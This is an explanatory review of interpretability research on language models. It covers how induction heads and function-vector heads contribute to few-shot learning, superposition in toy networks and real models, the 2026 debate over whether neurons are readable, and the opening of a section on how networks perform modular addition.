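| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B eliminated most of its advantage over guessing on the repetition task. Removing induction heads from InternLM2-20B reduced its performance less, but still much more than removing random heads did.

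The researchers then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. With 1% of heads blocked this way, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on repetition, close to the 59.7% it scored with the heads removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention often hurt performance more than removing the heads. This is good evidence that the attention pattern itself matters, not just other functions of the same heads. On the letter tasks, however, the blocked tokens were labels, newlines and colons, so the block would also disrupt any other mechanism that reads the labels through those heads.

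Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improve accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, ablating the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, while ablating random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, ablating induction heads eliminated the benefit. On hate speech detection, however, it reduced the benefit no more than ablating random heads did. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

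### Function-vector heads

On many few-shot tasks, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads. These are attention heads that carry a function vector, a pattern of activation that represents the task in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without seeing any examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they

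1. ran the model on correct prompts for a task and averaged the head's output,
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and
3. replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

This is a form of denoising. The researchers then took the top 2% of heads by this score and the top 2% by prefix matching. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

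This correlation complicates ablation, since removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment in two ways on 19 few-shot tasks. When they ablated heads by score alone, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of head widened with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

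This is strong evidence against the claim that induction heads explain *most* few-shot learning, at least for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. The second experiment leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, so it can't show whether induction is part of how those heads contribute to the task.

The two mechanisms also seem to be connected during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which later declined. The researchers never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They consider it less likely that these heads combine induction with other functions, because heads with little induction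 behaviour still matter greatly for few-shot accuracy.

The new account is also incomplete. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them work against the correct answer. A head can therefore be sensitive to the task in a prompt without helping to solve it.

### Two measures and an apparent disagreement

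Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt mostly measured different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though this advantage shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind mattered much more than random heads on this measure. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the measure "token-loss difference" and reserving "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

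The measures diverge because they depend on different abilities. Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, so a model that copies well will predict later tokens better. In many few-shot tasks, though, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. A model that sees "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can't find "Cairo" by copying.

This difference probably also helps explain the stronger results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy too. In their pattern tasks, the correct label is always one of a few words, such as "Foo" or "Bar", that occur in the examples, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Their ablations also didn't exclude the function-vector heads, so losing those may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

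### Training without a reward for copying

Ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not what it needed to learn. To study this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, introduced a training method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could predict, so the model still reads every token but isn't rewarded for copying. A token counts as predictable if it has already followed the same token earlier in the text. In "Mr Dursley met Mrs Dursley", where the name splits into D, urs and ley, HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "urs" and the second "ley". It keeps the loss on the second "D", because "Mrs D" is new.

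The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. To check whether having fewer training targets explained the drop, they also trained a model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5% and the HAPAX model with 13.3%.

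HAPAX also weakened the induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% during training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

Few-shot learning was much better preserved. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 "abstractive" tasks, which require the model to produce an answer rather than extract it from the prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore ran each task with standard prompts and with "target-excluded" prompts, whose examples never contain the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

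| Tasks and prompts | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, target excluded | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, target excluded | 4.7 | 18.1 |

With standard prompts, the two models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. With the target excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. On the sentence-level tasks, the normal model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% once it could no longer copy the right label, which shows why the control was needed.

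The HAPAX model learned these abstract tasks about as well as a normal model, and at about the same point in training, despite much weaker copying. This finding is more reliable than any advantage for HAPAX, because target-excluded prompts suit a model that has never been rewarded for repeating a label, while a normal model may copy a wrong one. The researchers saw similar trends with 2.8 billion parameters, and also confirmed that function-vector heads still formed and still mattered. This is evidence against the idea that induction heads must suddenly appear for few-shot learning to develop. It doesn't show that a model could do without induction heads entirely, because some remained. The absolute accuracies are also low (4–6% on word translation, for example), and stronger forms of few-shot learning might develop differently.

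The HAPAX experiments also helped clarify what the token-loss difference measures. The difference improved abruptly early in the normal model's training, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated it using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied. The abrupt improvement disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. So the improvement in the original measure mostly reflects the model learning to copy. This supports the claim that induction lowers the loss along a text, but leaves much less reason to treat that fall as a sign of general in-context learning.

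### Training with extra copying

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead encouraged copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short artificial sequences into ordinary training text. In the main version, each sequence consists of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. The probability that such a sequence precedes a natural text starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. In other versions, the second half repeats the tokens in reverse order, or the direction is chosen at random for each sequence. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for each method at a given size.

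In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and there were slightly more of them, but few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the best Bi-Induct model averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for ordinary training. Ordinary training was clearly better on 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing or transforming words, and predicted natural text better at every size.

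Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be visible in a model without being "load-bearing", that is, without the model's performance depending on it. They ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, average accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks fell by 19.5% in the ordinary model, by 14.5% in the model with forward copying and by 8.7% in the model with both directions. Random ablation lowered accuracy by no more than 4% in any of them. They suggest that Bi-Induct creates several redundant induction heads, so that losing some of them matters less.

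The evidence is weaker at the largest size, because there the *ordinary* model had higher early peaks of induction activity and more heads with a positive induction score. The study can therefore test for more induction without better learning only at the two smaller sizes. Bi-Induct also replaces some natural text with random tokens, which may itself have harmed performance. Even so, the study gives a good reason not to judge a head's importance by its prefix-matching score alone.

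### Grown and looped models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between the two kinds of head in models with unusual architectures. The baseline was a standard 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. A "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it also had 36, and each copy continued to train separately. A "looped" model had 28 different layers but ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

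The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's ablation method, including the step that leaves heads of the other kind intact, and got the same result. In all three models, ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

The balance between the two kinds of head varied with the architecture. When the researchers ablated larger fractions of the heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures. Growth seems to multiply induction heads that form early. In the final grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network.

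Kapl and colleagues also ablated 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each position in a text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads early in the text, but this effect then largely levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer. It eventually became the larger effect in the grown and looped models, but in the standard model, removing function-vector heads continued to raise the loss more throughout the 4,096-token context.

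## Superposition in toy networks and in language models

Attention-only models leave out MLP neurons, many of which seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation, since a single neuron may help represent several features whose directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that superposition occurs in a toy network. This network and its later variants lead to predictions about how many features a language model stores, how it arranges them, how its loss depends on its width, and what its neurons do. Some of these predictions have held up much better than others.

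### When two features should share a dimension

The basic toy squeezes n features into m dimensions and rebuilds them as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The features are independent and mostly zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how heavily errors on it count.

An example with two equally important features and one dimension shows why storing both features in the same dimension can reduce a network's error. Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store only the first feature and always output the mean, p, for the second. Its expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature, p(1 − p).

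Alternatively, the network could store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, with zero bias. If h is the stored number, the network outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| Input | Stored number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature gives an expected error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better when p < 1/3. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with one feature stored.

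This works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and even with the best bias the expected error would be 2p(1 − p), twice the error from storing only one feature. A linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

The features' relative importance also matters. If errors on the second feature count ten times as much as errors on the first, or a tenth as much, sharing a dimension helps only when p < 1/12, so it is usually better to give the more important feature the whole dimension.

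The same reasoning extends to larger networks. When features are very sparse, a nonzero input usually has just one active feature. The ReLU then removes any negative interference with the other outputs, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference.

### Phase changes and polytopes

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them. Superposition began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones.

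For a single feature, the change is abrupt. Each arrangement's error varies smoothly with sparsity, but the best arrangement switches where two error curves cross, as they do at p = 1/3 in the example above. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The researchers calculated where the curves cross for their own features, which take values between 0 and 1, and the trained networks showed the same sharp transitions.

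The networks also arranged their features in surprisingly regular ways. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. These fractions clustered at particular values:

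| Arrangement | Fraction of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere. The toy network also performs best when its features are far apart, and the shapes are most regular when all the features are equally common and important. If one of five features in a pentagon becomes rarer, the pentagon deforms, and at some point the network drops that feature and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs.

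Overlap also changes the network's end-to-end weights, WᵀW. The row for a stored feature would be (1, 0, 0, …) without superposition, but is more like (1, ε, −ε, …) with it, so an attacker can change the output by making many small changes to unrelated features. The toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. The researchers were reluctant to conclude that superposition causes the adversarial examples that fool real networks, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

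"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the geometry of features in its toy networks as almost "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a quirk of the toy model. It describes superposition itself, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as likely to carry over to real networks, but calls the geometry and the way it develops during training "much more uncertain".

### Neurons in the toy

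The toy model described so far has no neurons in its hidden layer. Rotating its hidden vectors and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the outputs, so no axis has special meaning. This makes it a reasonable model of the residual stream but a poor model of an MLP layer, where each neuron applies its own nonlinear function.

Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second toy, with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

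h = ReLU(W₁x), and then y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

One toy network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons began to serve several at once when the features were sparse enough. The network could then compute approximate absolute values for more features than its neurons could handle separately.

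Many of the polysemantic neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often have a clear meaning and its weaker ones don't. For some of the polysemantic neurons, a second neuron suppressed the interference they caused.

These results led the researchers to hypothesize more broadly that trained networks approximately simulate much larger, sparser ones. They suggested that one could avoid superposition during training, recover the features afterwards, or do both. Work on networks trained to be sparse takes the first approach, and most early tests on language models took the second.

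### Looking for the features of a language model

Researchers usually recover features through dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that a few of them add up to each activation. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), and then â = W_d f + b_d,

and training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the features f towards zero. The vector f has more entries than a. So while the toy compresses many sparse features into a few dimensions, the autoencoder tries to undo such a compression without knowing the original features.

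In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences, and many were much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, they extended the method to a version of Claude Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a forum post from that year summarising the work, says the researchers identified millions of features, which respond to the same concept across languages and across text and images.

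This supports the prediction that language models have more meaningful directions than dimensions, but it doesn't show how many features there are. The researcher chooses how many entries f has, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones. The usual summary scores are also a weak test, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score well too. Some features clearly come from what a trained model has learned, but a good average score doesn't show that most do.

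The reconstructions also left out information that the models used. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made the model predict text much worse. By Bushnaq's estimate, performance typically fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and other researchers replied that it is hard to convert a drop in performance into compute accurately. The missing information matters for replacement models built from learned features, which depend on such reconstructions.

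If two features overlap, the product of the weight matrices contains a nonzero connection between them, even if it is useless to the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic called these connections interference weights and studied them in a variant of the 2022 toy. They looked for a simple version that reproduced odd patterns in the weights of the 2023 one-layer language model, then compared the two. The comparison makes interference a plausible explanation for those patterns. But the researchers built the toy to match patterns they had already seen in a one-layer model, so the comparison doesn't test a new prediction on a full model.

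### Clusters and circles instead of polytopes

The feature arrangements found in language models don't look much like the toy's polytopes. In the basic toy, features are spread as far apart as possible, but in language models related features often lie close together. In Claude Sonnet, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is near those for other things in San Francisco and California. Researchers have also found the months of the year arranged in order around a circle.

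The toy model assumes that features are independent, which could explain this difference. Elhage and colleagues had already tested simple correlations in 2022. Their networks tended to store correlated features at right angles, or close together when there wasn't enough room. With even less room, a network merged two correlated features into a single direction that represented their sum. But these were small artificial groups of features, and the correlations in real text are much more complex.

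*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses real text to give the toy model's inputs realistic correlations. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records a 1 for every word that occurs in them and a 0 for every other word. The network is the same as in 2022, and the true features are still known, but words such as "December" and "Christmas" now tend to occur together.

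Interference can then be useful. The network rebuilds feature i as

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), with j running over all the other features.

Interference is the sum of the contributions that one feature's output receives from other features. In the original toy model, it is mostly noise that the ReLU has to remove. But if two words always occur together, the network can give both the same direction, with a squared length of 1/2. When the words occur, each one's output receives 1/2 from its own input and 1/2 from the other's, so the network reconstructs both perfectly. The squared lengths add up to 1, whereas storing the words separately would require 2. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours shared directions.

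Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 toy model, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The original account is therefore one case of a more general one, in which the arrangement depends on the correlations and the number of dimensions.

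With the real word data and 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by type, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they are most common. This is a good example of adding back, because the researchers changed one unrealistic assumption, kept the architecture, and got structures the original toy model couldn't explain.

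However, these clusters and circles are linked to language models only by resemblance. The researchers found them in an autoencoder that rebuilds lists of words and compared them with patterns that others had found in language models. Similar patterns can have different causes. The circle of months already appears in the word data under principal component analysis, a standard linear method, so finding one in a language model is weak evidence of how the model deals with interference. A direct test would be to train language models with different amounts of weight decay and check whether their features cluster more or less, as the toy model predicts.

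### Loss and width

Loss falls as language models get larger, closely following a power law in which loss is proportional to some power of model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could account for this, and used the toy model to make a numerical prediction.

The toy model's features had different frequencies, and weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay produced networks that stored only the most common features, so their loss came from the features they did not store. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, where α is greater than 1, the loss of such a network with m dimensions falls as 1/m^(α − 1), so the exponent depends only on the data.

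With little weight decay, or with a version of it that pushes every feature's vector towards length one, the networks represented nearly all the features in superposition. The loss then comes from overlap between the vectors. If only feature j is active, output i is off by roughly Wᵢ · Wⱼ, so the squared error grows with the square of this overlap. Two random vectors of length one in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, because the m squared coordinates of each vector add up to one. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m. The trained vectors for important features were more evenly spaced than random ones, but their squared overlaps also scaled as 1/m. When the researchers made the feature frequencies very uneven, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent above 1.

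To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. They studied four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. They then measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

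loss = C / m^a + a remainder that doesn't depend on size.

The fit used one exponent, a, for all the models but allowed the remainder to differ between model families and texts. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1. The exponent inferred from published results on Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is a quantitative comparison with full models, and the predicted exponent comes from geometry rather than from a fit to language-model losses. Token frequencies also help rule out the alternative that models store only the most common tokens. Their α is close to 1, so such a model should have an exponent near zero, far from the measured value. But both estimates are somewhat below 1, and Chinchilla's scaling was known before anyone made the prediction.

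Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of a 1/m law. An earlier toy model predicts the same exponent because many parameters do the same noisy task and their errors average out. Wider language models are also usually deeper, so the measured exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the two contributions should be about equal in well-designed models, but their toy model has no transformer layers, so it can't test this. Some overlap between tokens is unavoidable, since more than 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. The language models could have left rare tokens unrepresented, as the toy model does under strong weight decay, but they don't. This is evidence about the output matrix, but weaker evidence about abstract features deeper in the network.

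The researchers measured language models that others had already trained, so they could vary the amount of superposition only in the toy model. A stronger test would be to vary it in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Their account also implies that the loss should stop following a power law in width once a model has as many dimensions as independent features. If tokens are the features, that would happen when the width reaches the size of the vocabulary.

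### The 2026 case for readable neurons

Researchers first studied superposition because neurons looked polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 essay that introduced superposition with an example from InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

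The more important evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed features because there were too few neurons, the neurons in the new versions should have mixed them too.

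Cammarata also varied the size of the improved model over a 300-fold range and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might respond to cars in general, while a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the second toy of 2022 as an account of neurons in this image model, because the toy gives reason to expect smaller networks to pack more unrelated features into each neuron. However, merging related concepts is similar to what the toy does with correlated features.

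For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and the audits count each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles seemed to have one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures came from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its function during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

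Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether that is one theme or three. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the change in standards may also explain much of it.

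Tests that measure effects on the model depend less on such judgements. In a companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, looked at Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers

- zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, which raised the loss by only 2.9%,
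- traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have one role or a single role that clearly dominates, and
- had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text.

Random text is an easy comparison, so the 95% figure is weak evidence that the descriptions can separate closely related topics. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

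Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream, which can be very different. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two prompts with little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John".

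Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested neurons by switching them off or moving their output to other layers, and found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Models usually spread a fact over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Making the model get a fact wrong typically requires changing many of them.

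These results conflict with the second toy, in which a polysemantic neuron takes part in computing several unrelated outputs and other neurons help cancel the errors. If this were common in Llama, many neurons would add mixtures of unrelated concepts. However, the finding depends on a tool that translates each neuron's output into readable concepts, and on a judgement about which concepts are related.

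*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoders and found that neurons describe a model's computations just as sparsely. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. This weakens a practical argument for dictionary learning, since using the original neurons avoids the reconstruction errors that an autoencoder adds.

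### How many neurons a model needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the claim about sparse activity. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found the fewest neurons they could keep per token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have many more of them.

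| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, because it processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. These results make it harder to understand a whole prediction by reading its neurons one at a time. They don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, since a model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons that each have one clear role.

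Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look more selective than they are. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such models should have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally easy to interpret. inneratom-ai found that neurons in an expert respond to unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the model sends to that expert. When they grouped the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own routing, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

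### Neurons and the residual stream

Finding interpretable neurons in a language model doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also explains that superposition is only one of several reasons a neuron might be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them without superposition. Neurons could also look polysemantic because some features aren't directions, or because the network represents some inputs without separate features.

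Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, and in the residual stream this is likely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from the fact that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. A transformer with 32 layers and four neurons per layer for every dimension of the stream has 128 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors couldn't all be at right angles. Many neurons may write similar things, but if there are more distinct concepts than dimensions, some of the concepts' vectors must overlap.

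In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to its full capacity, but not among its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression far more, and that superposition everywhere would cause so much interference that the work of correcting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that a method for breaking a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. The first two arguments are about efficiency, so they make it plausible that language models have superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, but don't show that they do.

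The 2026 findings are therefore evidence mainly against the second 2022 toy model, which has neurons in its hidden layer. The first represents a space without special axes, such as the residual stream, and the overlapping token directions that Liu and colleagues measured still support it. The findings also remove some of the original motivation for superposition, which researchers proposed largely to explain polysemantic neurons.

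The first toy model represents each feature as a direction, an assumption that researchers now dispute. Under this assumption, doubling a vector doubles the feature's strength, and adding two vectors makes both features present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards one task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated third.

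These results show that later layers can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show how often the model uses such codes for its own features. Ordinary steering vectors and linear readouts often work well, as Hewitt agrees. Much of the residual stream may still be a sum of feature directions, as in the toy model, but changing one direction can have effects that the toy model would not predict.

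## Modular addition and arithmetic in language models

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how small networks do this. Language models also add numbers, so researchers can test whether those models use the same algorithm as the small networks.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no LayerNorm. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and its output is one of 113 answers. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

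### Adding angles

The trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and
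 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

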